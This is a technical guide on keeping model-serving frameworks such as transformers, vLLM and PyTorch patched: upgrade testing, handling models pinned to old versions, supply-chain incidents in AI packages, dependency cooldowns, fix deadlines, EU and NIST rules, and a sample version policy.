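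Comparing generated text is less informative because a rounding difference can swap two tokens with nearly equal scores, which changes everything after that point. Feeding both versions the same stored tokens avoids this. For embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for search, the operator compares those lists. vLLM's developers switched off their test for GTE, a model of this type, because its numbers had changed on version 5.

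The last check is accuracy on the model's actual task. Suppose a classifier's score on 1,000 labelled examples falls from 90.0% to 89.5%. The classifier may have lost five correct answers, or lost 40 and gained 35, which is a much bigger change. The vLLM team stores each question, answer and raw response so its developers can examine individual failures.

#### Speed and memory

An upgrade can pass every other test and still make a service too slow. Luu describes two problems in vLLM 0.20.0. One broke the gpt-oss model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips when several chips shared it, and the other sharply slowed DeepSeek V4 on a different Nvidia system. The project had no test that ran these models from start to finish on that hardware, so both problems reached users and required emergency releases. By July 2026, its developers were testing 17 combinations of model and hardware every night.

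An operator needs to test the new version's performance only on its own models and hardware, at the number of simultaneous requests it normally serves. Useful measurements are the delay before the first token, the time per later token, startup time and peak graphics-card memory. Peak memory needs a strict limit, because a server that uses slightly more than before may fail only under heavy load.

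### Releasing in stages and rescanning

The operator should first send the new image a small share of one model's traffic, perhaps 5%, and watch errors and response times. The operator then updates the remaining servers in order of risk, starting with any that load models chosen by users. If someone changes the image to correct a problem, all the tests have to run again. The vLLM project applies this rule to each release candidate and delays the release if no candidate passes.

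Keeping the old image allows a quick rollback if something goes wrong, but rolling back also restores the vulnerabilities, so the image should have a deletion date.

Finally, the operator runs pip-audit inside the environment of each running server and compares the server's image digest with that of the tested image. A server that failed to restart can still be running the old version. The operator then records the new version and the date of the check in the inventory.

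### When vLLM began to accept transformers 5

CVE-2026-4372 is especially hard to fix for anyone using transformers 4, because no 4.x release includes the patch. In notes reproduced by CodSpeed, a performance-testing service, Hugging Face had already called 4.57.4 the last patch release of version 4, though two more followed.

Operators who serve models with vLLM also had to wait for vLLM:

| vLLM version | Support for transformers 5 |
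|---|---|
| 0.12.0 | Uses 4.57.3, with early preparation for version 5 |
| 0.19.0 | Corrects many models for version 5; Gemma 4 needs 5.5.0 or later |
| 0.19.1, about 18 April 2026 | Moves to 5.5.4 |
| 0.20.0 | Makes version 5 the supported baseline |
| 0.21.0, about 15 May 2026 | Declares support for version 4 deprecated |

vLLM therefore made the general move to version 5 in release 0.19.1, about six weeks after Hugging Face released the fix. vLLM 0.19.0 already required version 5 for Google's Gemma 4, but not for its other models. The notes for vLLM 0.21.0 call version 4 "deprecated", which means that the developers plan to end support for it but have not yet done so.

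### Models that cap the version

vLLM's tracker lists the highest transformers version that works for some models, mostly those with custom code. We call this version the model's cap. The table gives each model's cap and the reason for it, both from the tracker, along with its later status.

| Model | Cap | Cause of the failure | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Vision | 4.57 | Its custom configuration does not always define the text part of the model | Corrected in vLLM 0.21.0, removed in 0.29.0 |
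| PLaMo 2 | 4.57 | Its code gives a list of shared weights where version 5 expects a dictionary | Removed in vLLM 0.27.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 4.57 | Its custom code for preparing inputs does not work on version 5 | vLLM 0.29.0 has a correction for MiniCPM-o |
| FireRedLID | 5.1 | From 5.2, its code fails on a missing `__name__` attribute | Removed in vLLM 0.29.0 |
| Tarsier2 | 5.3 | Transformers split a configuration class in two | Issue closed by August 2026 |
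| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 5.3 | It uses internal image code that transformers later removed | No correction recorded in the tracker |

The release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0* list HyperCLOVAX and FireRedLID as removed. The developers had made HyperCLOVAX work on version 5 by copying its configuration into vLLM, but dropped the model eight minor versions later. An operator can still serve it with an earlier vLLM release, but would miss vLLM's own security fixes. For example, version 0.29.0 rejects oversized media files before downloading them in full.

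A closed issue does not prove that a model works, so the operator has to load the model to check. vLLM's *[Transformers v5] Tarsier2ForConditionalGeneration* (2026) traces that failure to a malformed `config.json` and was closed by August, but the tracker still listed the cap.

Conversely, a model that fails the test may still work in vLLM. InternVL2, an image-and-text model, was still on the list in August because its custom code reads weight values while transformers builds the model. Version 5 first builds a model without values and fills them in later, so the code crashes. But vLLM's *[Transformers v5] InternVL2* (2026) says the crash occurs in the transformers run that produces reference answers for the test. vLLM has its own code for the model and may serve it correctly, though nobody can confirm this by comparing its answers with those from transformers 5.

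Even a transformers version cap above 5.0 can leave a model on version 4. Tarsier2 and Phi-4 could use 5.3.0, which fixes CVE-2026-4372 but not CVE-2026-5241. But vLLM 0.21.0 excludes every transformers release from 5.0 to 5.4, so the newest version that satisfies both the cap and vLLM is 4.57.6.

### Options for a capped model

The capped model should first move to its own image so that it no longer holds back the others. The operator then has five options for the capped model itself:

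| Option | Flaws it stops | Main cost | Does the scanner still report them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port the model's code to version 5 | All those fixed in the new version | Development and full retesting | No |
| Patch 4.57.6 privately | Only those someone has patched | A patch and a test for each flaw, including future ones | Yes |
| Serve without transformers | All flaws in transformers, and those in PyTorch if that goes too | Converting the model, if the new program supports it | No, once the packages are gone |
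| Isolate it and load only reviewed files | Malicious configurations, weights and checkpoints, but not slow regular expressions | File reviews and network rules | Yes |
| Retire it | All | Users need a replacement | No, once the server and image are gone |

#### Porting the code

vLLM's developers prefer to add the model to transformers itself, where Hugging Face maintains the code. They consider this faster than waiting for the model's author, who may never update it. InternVL2 should be fairly easy to port because its text part is the existing Qwen2 model. They recommend the same for Isaac, another image-and-text model, whose problems go beyond one failing test according to vLLM's *[Transformers v5] IsaacForConditionalGeneration* (2026). A ported model no longer needs `trust_remote_code=True`, which removes a further risk.

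A smaller repair is to edit a private copy of the model's Python files, which the operator then has to maintain. For PLaMo 2, replacing the list with a dictionary may take only a few lines, though other incompatibilities could appear afterwards.

#### Patching the old version

A private patch for CVE-2026-4372 has to reproduce both parts of Hugging Face's fix in pull request 44395, which ignores the private settings in `config.json` and adds a consent check before a kernel runs. Ignoring the settings alone would close the known attack, but without the consent check, an attacker who found another way to name a kernel could still get it to run. A developer has to adapt the official patch by hand because it does not apply cleanly to the older code.

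For this flaw, uninstalling the optional `kernels` package is much simpler, if the model works without it. Likewise, PyTorch 2.6 or later protects against CVE-2026-1839, but CVE-2026-5241 and CVE-2026-80047 would still need their own patches.

pip-audit will keep reporting a patched copy. Renaming the version to something like `4.57.6+fix1` makes matters worse, because a default scan then skips transformers, as it does PyTorch builds with a suffix, and hides the unpatched flaws too.

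#### Serving without transformers

Some programs, such as llama.cpp and ONNX Runtime, run converted models without transformers. They support many common model designs but are less likely to support a model with unusual custom code. Conversion often requires the old transformers version, so it should take place on an isolated machine.

Moving to vLLM does not remove the transformers library. According to the vLLM project, vLLM can run some models through transformers code. The share of models run this way is growing, as vLLM 0.26.0 switched Olmo and Olmo 2 to transformers code, and 0.29.0 switched Olmo 3 and two Hunyuan models.

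#### Isolating the model

Pluto Security recommends loading models in containers that have no passwords, no outgoing network access and few file permissions. With Docker, the setup could look like this:

```
docker network create --internal models
docker run --network models --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --env HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 --env HF_HOME=/tmp/hf \
  --volume /srv/reviewed/plamo-2:/model:ro \
  plamo-server:4.57.6
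```

The internal network has no route to the internet. A separate proxy, connected to both this network and the outside, passes users' requests to the model. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops Hugging Face's libraries from contacting the Hub, but malicious code could ignore the setting, so the protection comes from the network's lack of an internet route. The container has read-only access to the model's files.

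The usual attack through CVE-2026-4372 has to download a kernel, so blocking the network stops it. Blocking the network does not stop attacks through CVE-2026-5241, because the attacker's code can already be among the model's files. Someone therefore has to review those files. The reviewer should check every Python file, look for private fields and nested `trust_remote_code` settings in `config.json`, and reject pickle files if a safetensors version exists.

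For many capped models, the flaws that bypass `trust_remote_code=False` add little risk. PLaMo 2, for example, needs its custom code, so its operator has already set the option to `True`. An attacker who controls the model's repository can then put malicious code in its Python files without using any vulnerability. Reviewing a pinned copy of those files protects against both attacks.

Slow regular expressions remain a problem because users' text still reaches the model. Limits on request length and processing time, together with an automatic restart, reduce the damage. The scanner will keep reporting every finding, so the operator needs an approved exception with an end date.

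#### Choosing between them

If request logs show that nobody still uses the model, the operator should retire it. Otherwise, isolation is usually the best immediate measure because it takes little time and leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Porting is the better long-term solution, since an isolated model will keep getting new vulnerability findings for as long as it runs. A private patch makes most sense for a service that has to load many models on the old version, because reviewing each one would take too long.

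### Signs of a false repair

#### The file has changed but the server has not

A requirements file may pin transformers 5.17.0 while the service still runs 4.57.6, because nobody rebuilt the image or the deployment settings still point to the old digest. Checking the running version and the image digest catches either mistake.

If someone runs `pip install --upgrade transformers` inside a running container, pip replaces the files on disk, but the server process keeps the old code in memory until it restarts. pip-audit reads the installed packages, so it reports the new version even while the old code is running. If the platform later replaces the container, the new one starts from the old image, and the vulnerable version returns. The only reliable evidence of which version is running is the version number that the server process writes to its log at startup.

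#### Someone has hidden the finding

A scan may come back clean only because its command contains `--ignore-vuln`. Running it once without that option shows which findings were hidden. A search for ignored findings has to cover CVE, PYSEC and GHSA identifiers. The documentation on PyPI shows that the option has no field for recording why a finding was ignored, so each ignored identifier should have a comment next to it with the affected version, the evidence and a review date. An ignored finding without a comment should count as open.

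#### An automatic fix has broken another requirement

`pip-audit --fix` upgrades vulnerable packages, and adding `--dry-run` lists the planned changes without making them. Neither shows whether the models will still work. Installing the fixed version named in an advisory can easily violate another package's version limits. On a server with vLLM 0.9, for example, any fix that moves transformers to version 5 exceeds vLLM's upper limit.

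When pip upgrades one package in an existing environment, it may print a warning about such a conflict and install the new version anyway. The vulnerability finding disappears, while vLLM may crash at its next start or fail only for certain models. This command lists the conflicts:

```
python -m pip check
```

An image build should stop if the command finds any. The repair then has to restart with a full dependency resolution, using a newer vLLM if necessary.

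## Setting rules for framework versions

A patched server goes out of date again unless someone has the job of updating it. A policy assigns that job and specifies how old a framework version may become, how quickly a fix must reach production, and who can allow an exception.

### Owners and minimum versions

Each shared image needs one named owner who can change it, and a deputy. If 70 teams with models on one image share responsibility for it, any team can delay an upgrade and nobody in particular has to do it. The teams still have to supply test inputs and expected outputs for their own models. If a model fails on the new image and its team can't fix it within, say, two weeks, the model moves to a separate image owned by that team. The team that needs the old version then bears the burden of staying on it, while the other 69 models get the upgrade.

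A minimum version is the oldest a service may run without an exception. In early December 2026, a sensible minimum for transformers is 5.22.2, which includes the fixes for that year's four flaws and November's tighter restrictions on Jinja templates. For PyTorch it is 2.6.0, which fixes the `torch.load` flaw. An organisation could instead require services to stay within three minor versions of the newest release. But Hugging Face used to make a minor release every five weeks and, between March and September 2026, made one about every two weeks, which would have cut the permitted lag from fifteen weeks to about six. A limit on the image's age, such as 90 days, does not change with the release schedule.

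### Lock files or open ranges

With open version ranges, every rebuild installs new fixes without anyone editing a file, but it can also install a malicious release. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many companies' language models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), these versions had more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically. Operators who installed from an existing lock file kept the older, clean version.

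The lock file should contain a hash, or checksum, for every package file. PyPI doesn't count the output of `pip freeze` as a lock file because it lacks hashes, but `pip-compile --generate-hashes` adds them. Without hashes, even an exact version pin may not guarantee the same files, because a project could add new files to an old release. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have used this to poison a version that thousands of operators had pinned years earlier. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that the index has blocked such uploads since July. PyPI knows of no attack of this kind, but it advises users not to rely on the block yet.

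Lock files are the better choice for a host with many models if someone updates them on a schedule. A program such as GitHub's Dependabot can propose each update, and the image's owner then runs the tests and approves it.

Coding agents can make these changes too, but they need the same checks. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes on GitHub. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already public vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for humans. A fixed version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The comparison is loose because the agents and humans may have had different tasks, but a scan before approval would catch both groups' mistakes.

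### Malicious releases of AI packages

Since late 2024, attackers have repeatedly published harmful versions of real AI packages, usually after taking over part of a project's release process.

- Ultralytics makes object-detection models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces four malicious releases to its automated build process and a stolen token. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that they used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency.
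- Xinference is a serving framework. Its maintainers withdrew three releases after users reported strange behaviour, according to Satou (2026), in *TeamPCP strikes again*.
- PyTorch Lightning organises training code. Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, reports that the attacker bypassed the project's usual build system, and that the malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the package.
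- The package `mistralai` fell victim to a worm, a program that spreads by itself. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026) describes how it stole credentials and used them to infect every other package it could reach.
- LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October 2026. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit and to approve malicious packages, which reached Docker users as well as PyPI.
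- Microsoft's `agent-framework` is for building AI agents. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) describes two releases from the legitimate publisher's account that stole cloud credentials.

| Package | Date of the malicious release | How long it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics | 4–7 December 2024 | Over 12 hours in total |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
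| Xinference | 22 April 2026 | Users reported it the same day |
| PyTorch Lightning | 30 April 2026 | A few hours |
| `mistralai` | By 12 May 2026 | Unknown |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | October 2026 | Unknown |
| `agent-framework` | 17 November 2026 | Under an hour |

The times for Xinference come from NSFOCUS's *Xinference PyPI Supply Chain Poisoning Warning* (2026), and those for `agent-framework` come from Read's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026).

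Upgrading or downgrading the package does not undo such an attack, because the attacker already has the passwords. In an advisory reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the PyTorch Lightning maintainers tell users to replace all exposed credentials and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. A policy therefore needs a separate procedure for malicious releases, with a deadline measured in hours.

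The rules should also apply to build tools. The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an image scanner that a careful operator might use. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically through a reference whose contents could change, instead of pinning it to a commit, so when attackers compromised Trivy, they obtained LiteLLM's publishing token.

### How long to wait

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes an installer ignore releases younger than a set number of days. The developer William Woodruff argued for it in November 2025 in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. Introducing that piece, Willison (2025) notes that attacks through popular packages often have a window of only a few hours before someone notices, so people who automatically upgrade on release day run the greatest risk. In eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined, the window was under a week, according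 to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports the same pattern in a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a routine update.

A three-day wait would have been enough for every case in the table with a known duration. But these samples favour waiting because they include only attacks that somebody caught. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that some malicious code stays inactive until it reaches the right target, which can take longer than any waiting period. Sonatype has an interest in the argument because it sells information about which releases are safe, but GitHub also accepts that waiting does little against dormant backdoors. Waiting is still better than installing releases on their first day, but the risk of dormant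 backdoors is a good reason to keep passwords off model servers as well.

Another objection is that waiting works only while other people don't wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* instead proposes a queue on the central package index, where scanners could examine each release before anyone can install it. Some evidence supports the objection. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how developers of other projects noticed the Ultralytics attack when their applications began mining cryptocurrency. If nobody had installed those releases, discovery might have taken longer. But security researchers also scan new packages without using them in production, and reports from researchers PyPI trusts triggered an automatic block on another compromised package, telnyx.

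A queue for everyone would be better, but a single host cannot impose one on PyPI. It can instead run a private copy of the package index for its own servers and admit releases only after a delay and a scan. NSFOCUS recommends such a copy. The copy also saves the host from configuring the delay on every machine.

#### What waiting costs

Waiting before adopting new releases delays security fixes. When a fix is released before the flaw is disclosed, though, the delay matters less than having regular updates. Hugging Face fixed CVE-2026-4372 in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, and the flaw became public on 24 May. A host with a seven-day wait could have adopted that version from 11 March, 74 days before disclosure, if its serving framework allowed it. A host that upgraded only after a scanner alert would have started on 24 May.

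Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026) recommends waiting a week before installing a new release. That seems right for model servers too, because an operator needs several days to test a new framework version. A three-day wait is defensible for teams that update weekly. Snyk waits a fixed 21 days before automatically proposing an upgrade, which would put a host one or two minor releases of transformers behind before testing began.

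### Letting security fixes through early

Waiting to update is riskier once a flaw is public, because attackers can study it. GitHub's Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from its default waiting period (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts its waiting period automatically when the installed version has a security advisory.

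A commenter in the Lobsters thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* warned that such an exemption encourages attackers to target the exempted releases. The risk depends on how broad the exemption is. Suppose an advisory names transformers 5.17.0 as the fix, and an attacker with a stolen token publishes a malicious 5.17.1 the next day. A rule that allows "the newest transformers" during an emergency would let the malicious version through, while a rule that allows only the version named in the advisory would block it.

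Even the named version deserves a quick check by a person, because an attacker could control its publisher's account. The image's owner can compare the package with the source code and release notes in the project's repository. This comparison would have raised suspicion about the two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning because, according to Costa, neither had a matching release on GitHub.

The exemption should also cover only the package that needs it. PyPI's guidance shows how to lift the wait in pip with `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D`, but this applies to the whole installation, so new transitive dependencies can enter too. The installer uv can make an exception for one package:

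```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P7D"
exclude-newer-package = { transformers = "2026-09-10T00:00:00Z" }
```

The first setting makes uv ignore releases from the past seven days. The second lets uv use transformers releases uploaded before 10 September, including 5.17.0 from 9 September. Someone has to delete the second setting afterwards, or it will block every later transformers release, including the next security fix.

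### Deadlines by grade

A deadline for fixing a flaw is fairer if it runs from the publication of the advisory than from the day a scan finds the flaw. The publication date is the same for every team and anyone can check it, while a deadline based on scans gives a team that scans once a month up to a month extra. The release date of the fix would be too early for many flaws. For example, vLLM users could not generally move to transformers 5 until about six weeks after the fix for CVE-2026-4372, though they could by the time the flaw became public.

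If no fixed version exists, or the fix will not install, the deadline should still apply to whatever protection is possible, such as isolating the model or switching it off. Otherwise nobody would have to deal with flaws that have no usable fix. A finding counts as closed only when the fixed version is running on every affected server.

Reasonable starting deadlines are 3 days for Urgent findings, 14 for High, 45 for Medium and 90 for Low. No study has shown that these are the right numbers. A team should check them against how long its last few upgrades took, because people learn to ignore deadlines they always miss.

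### When a finding should block a release

An automated check can block a new image from production or let it through with a warning. Warnings are easy to ignore, but blocking too much can keep worse software in use. For example, an image that upgrades transformers from 4.57.6 to 5.5.0 still contains CVE-2026-80047, which can leave unwanted files on the disk. A check that blocks every finding would reject that image and keep 4.57.6 in production, along with its flaws that let an attacker run code.

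A better check compares the new image with the one it replaces. It should block an image that adds an Urgent or High finding, and allow one that only removes findings, even if some remain. The remaining findings keep their deadlines. The check should also block an image if the scanner skipped transformers or PyTorch, because the scan would miss any vulnerabilities in the skipped package.

Some tools limit the number of findings instead. VibeGuard, a checking program described by Xie (2026), has three settings. The default allows no critical or high findings and up to five medium ones, the strict setting allows almost no findings, and the permissive one allows three high and ten medium findings. Xie tested it on eight artificial projects, and all three settings gave the correct decision each time, so the test can't show which limits work best. For shared images, one disputed advisory can also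 push a harmless image over the limit.

### Exceptions and rescans

An exception allows a service to miss a deadline or stay below a minimum version. It needs an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and it should name the protection that replaces the upgrade. For the language model PLaMo 2, whose code fails on transformers 5, it could read:

```
Service      PLaMo 2, on its own image
Version      transformers 4.57.6 (minimum is 5.22.2)
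Findings     CVE-2026-4372, CVE-2026-5241, CVE-2026-80047,
             CVE-2026-1839
Owner        Head of the translation team
Reason       Custom model code fails on transformers 5
Protection   No internet route; reviewed files pinned to a commit
Granted      14 December 2026
Expires      14 March 2027
Ends early   If anyone adds internet access or lets users choose files
```

Someone outside the owner's team should approve any renewal, because the owner has the most to gain from another extension. If an exception expires without a renewal, the service has to meet the ordinary rule or shut down.

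Services that never change need regular rescans, since new advisories keep appearing for old versions. A daily check of each image's saved SBOM takes few resources. It should include images retired within the past year, because an advisory for a malicious release can appear after the image that contained it is retired. The PyTorch Lightning attack took place on 30 April 2026, but the entry in PyPA's database dates from 29 June. A server that ran the malicious version 2.6.3 for one week in May would pass a scan of its current packages in July, although the attacker might still have its passwords. Only a check of the old package list would show that the server had run that version.

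### Publisher, platform and deployer

The people who publish a model, run the hosting platform and deploy the model can each fix different things:

| Party | Can reasonably do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model publisher | State which framework versions work, provide safetensors files, and keep custom model code compatible with new releases | Upgrade anyone else's server |
| Hosting platform | List every package in its images, patch them, announce end dates and warn customers on old images | Know how each customer uses a model |
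| Deployer | Choose the image, test the model, grade findings and move to new versions | Patch an image that only the platform can change |

If a platform builds the image and gives customers no way to alter it, the platform should have to meet the deadline for patching it. If a deployer picks the image by version number, as on SageMaker, the platform should have to offer a patched image and warn its users, and the deployer should have to switch to the patched image.

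Deployers should not assume that a platform's security scan covers framework versions. Hugging Face's documentation for the Hub describes scans of uploaded files for malware, leaked passwords and dangerous pickle instructions, along with model scans by the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. It does not describe any check of a repository's `requirements.txt`, or of the packages installed in a Space, against an advisory database. This is consistent with the many outdated applications that Gu and colleagues found on Hugging Face and similar platforms.

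#### What publishers and users want

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software which rules would help most. Publishers preferred standard model names, enforced version numbering, and a diagram showing which models derive from which. Users preferred a mandatory template for model documentation, mandatory disclosure of dependencies, and standard model names.

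In the survey, dependencies meant parent models and whatever the training depended on. No question covered the packages on a server, so the users' wish for disclosure does not show that they support listing framework versions. Only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users responded, so the results are at best a rough guide to what either group would accept.

Publishers showed little enthusiasm for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs), which extend SBOMs to cover a model's training data, licence and origins. None chose a tool for generating AIBOMs as an improvement, and 32% expected resistance to such a tool. Some users worried that these tools would produce incomplete or false information.

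#### What AI bills of materials contain

Current AIBOMs would not help much with framework versions even if publishers adopted them. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, using a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool also scores each AIBOM's completeness out of 100, and the average was 54.31 and the highest 68.70. Basic identifying fields were always present, but only 19.51% of the information expected from the model's documentation was present.

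The tool may cause part of the shortfall. Two of its five metadata fields were present for almost every model and the other three for almost none, which suggests that the tool rarely finds a source for those three. Even an AIBOM that scored 100 might not show which version of transformers runs the model, because none of the five scored categories covers installed software packages.

Whoever builds the image can best list its packages, since the list depends on what the build installed. A host should therefore generate an SBOM for each image and link it to any AIBOMs for the models that run in that image.

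### Legal duties and official guidance

#### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for "products with digital elements" sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the European Union. Most of its duties apply to manufacturers, meaning those who develop a product, or have it developed, and market it under their own name.

The Act covers only some hosted models. If a company sells a translation app that cannot work without the company's own model server, the server counts as part of the product. A model that customers use only through a website is usually outside the Act, though other EU security law may apply to its operator. A university that runs a model for its own staff doesn't place a product on the market.

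The Act takes effect in stages:

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining product and vulnerability-handling duties apply |

Article 14 requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability is being actively exploited, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. These duties also cover products already on the market. A published proof of concept alone does not trigger a report, because the Act requires reliable evidence that someone has used the flaw against a system without its owner's permission.

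From December 2027, manufacturers must deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix any found later "without delay". The Act does not specify a number of days, so an organisation still has to choose its own deadlines. Manufacturers must provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and release them separately from new features where technically possible. Separating them could be difficult with transformers, whose 2026 security fixes came only in version 5 releases that also changed other behaviour.

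Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence over the components in their products, including free open-source ones. A company whose product contains an outdated copy of transformers therefore can't leave it to Hugging Face to deal with the problem.

The Act requires an SBOM that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. If a service's requirements file contains only `vllm`, an SBOM that meets this minimum could leave out transformers and PyTorch. A complete list is no harder to generate, and only a complete list helps find framework flaws.

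#### NIST's guidance

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (2022) recommends that software producers keep a record of the components in each release, look for vulnerabilities continuously, and assess and fix what they find. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also from NIST, adds advice for AI, such as checking the origin and security of acquired models before using them.

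The AI guidance is for people who produce models, build them into other systems or acquire such systems. It doesn't cover deployment or day-to-day operation, so a company that only hosts finished models won't find rules for maintaining its servers. The company can still use the guidance to ask suppliers, for example, which components a release contains and how quickly they fix flaws. Neither document sets a minimum version of any framework, and neither is binding unless a contract or another rule makes it so.

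### A sample policy

The invented host with 120 models on three images could adopt this policy from Monday 7 December 2026:

```
FRAMEWORK VERSION POLICY

Owners       Every image has an owner and a deputy. Every model has
             an owner who supplies its tests. The platform team shuts
             down models without an owner after 30 days' notice.
Minimum      transformers 5.22.2 and PyTorch 2.6.0. No image may be
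             older than 90 days.
Updates      Lock files with hashes. Owners update, test and rebuild
             every month.
Waiting      7 days for new releases. A security fix may enter at once
             if an advisory names that exact version and a second
             person has compared it with the project's repository.
Deadlines    Urgent 3 days, High 14, Medium 45, Low 90, counted from
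             publication of the advisory. For older findings and
             versions below the minimum, counted from the start of
             this policy or of the new minimum. If no fix will
             install, isolate or stop the service by the deadline.
Release      Block an image that adds an Urgent or High finding, or
             whose scan skipped transformers or PyTorch. Otherwise
             warn.
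Exceptions   Owner, reason, protection and expiry within 90 days.
             Someone outside the owner's team approves renewals.
Rescans      Daily, for all running images and those retired in the
             past year.
Malicious    Disconnect affected servers the same day, replace their
releases     credentials and rebuild from a clean image.
```

Without the deadline for older findings, almost every finding from earlier in 2026 would be overdue on the first day, and the list of missed deadlines would be useless for deciding what to do first.

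Suppose that the 4.57.6 image, which includes `kernels`, runs a public demo that loads any Hub repository a visitor names. Another three of its models have custom code that fails on transformers 5, and the other 31 are trusted models pinned to a commit. On the 4.36.2 image, users' text can reach slow regular expressions, which the team has graded Medium. The policy then requires:

| Current image | Models | Highest grade | Action | Deadline |
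|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.57.6 | 1 public demo | Urgent | Move to a tested image with 5.22.2 or later, or close the demo | 10 December |
| 4.36.2 | 70 | Medium | Test and move to the new image | 21 January |
| 4.57.6 | 31 trusted models | Low | Test and move to the new image | 7 March |
| 4.57.6 | 3 with custom code | Low | Isolate on a separate image with an exception, then port or retire | 7 March |
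| 5.6.0 | 15 | Low | Test and move to the new image | 7 March |

One image can have several deadlines because grades depend on how each service uses the framework. The host still needs to build only one replacement instead of three. Once the new image works for the demo, the other teams can test their models on the same image, which is rebuilt each month.

### Measuring whether the policy works

These measures are harder to misread than the total number of findings:

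| Measure | What would be a bad sign |
|---|---|
| Share of models at or above the minimum version, according to server startup logs | The share in requirements files is higher than the share on servers |
| Days from advisory to repair, by grade, including findings still open | The median is short, but a few findings stay open for months |
| Exceptions past their expiry date, and those renewed more than once | The same models appear every quarter |
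| Share of models with a complete scan in the past week | Scans keep skipping the same packages |
| Updates that the team had to roll back | The share rises after deadlines become shorter |
| Time needed to list every model on a named package version | The answer takes days |

A host that includes open findings in its repair times avoids the bias in Liu and colleagues' 11-day median. It can also report the oldest open finding next to the median, because a median alone can hide a few neglected models.

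The last measure is a quarterly drill in which someone picks a package and version, such as `agent-framework` 1.26.1, and asks which models have run it in the past year and which credentials their servers held. During a real attack, the host would need those answers within hours to know which credentials to replace.
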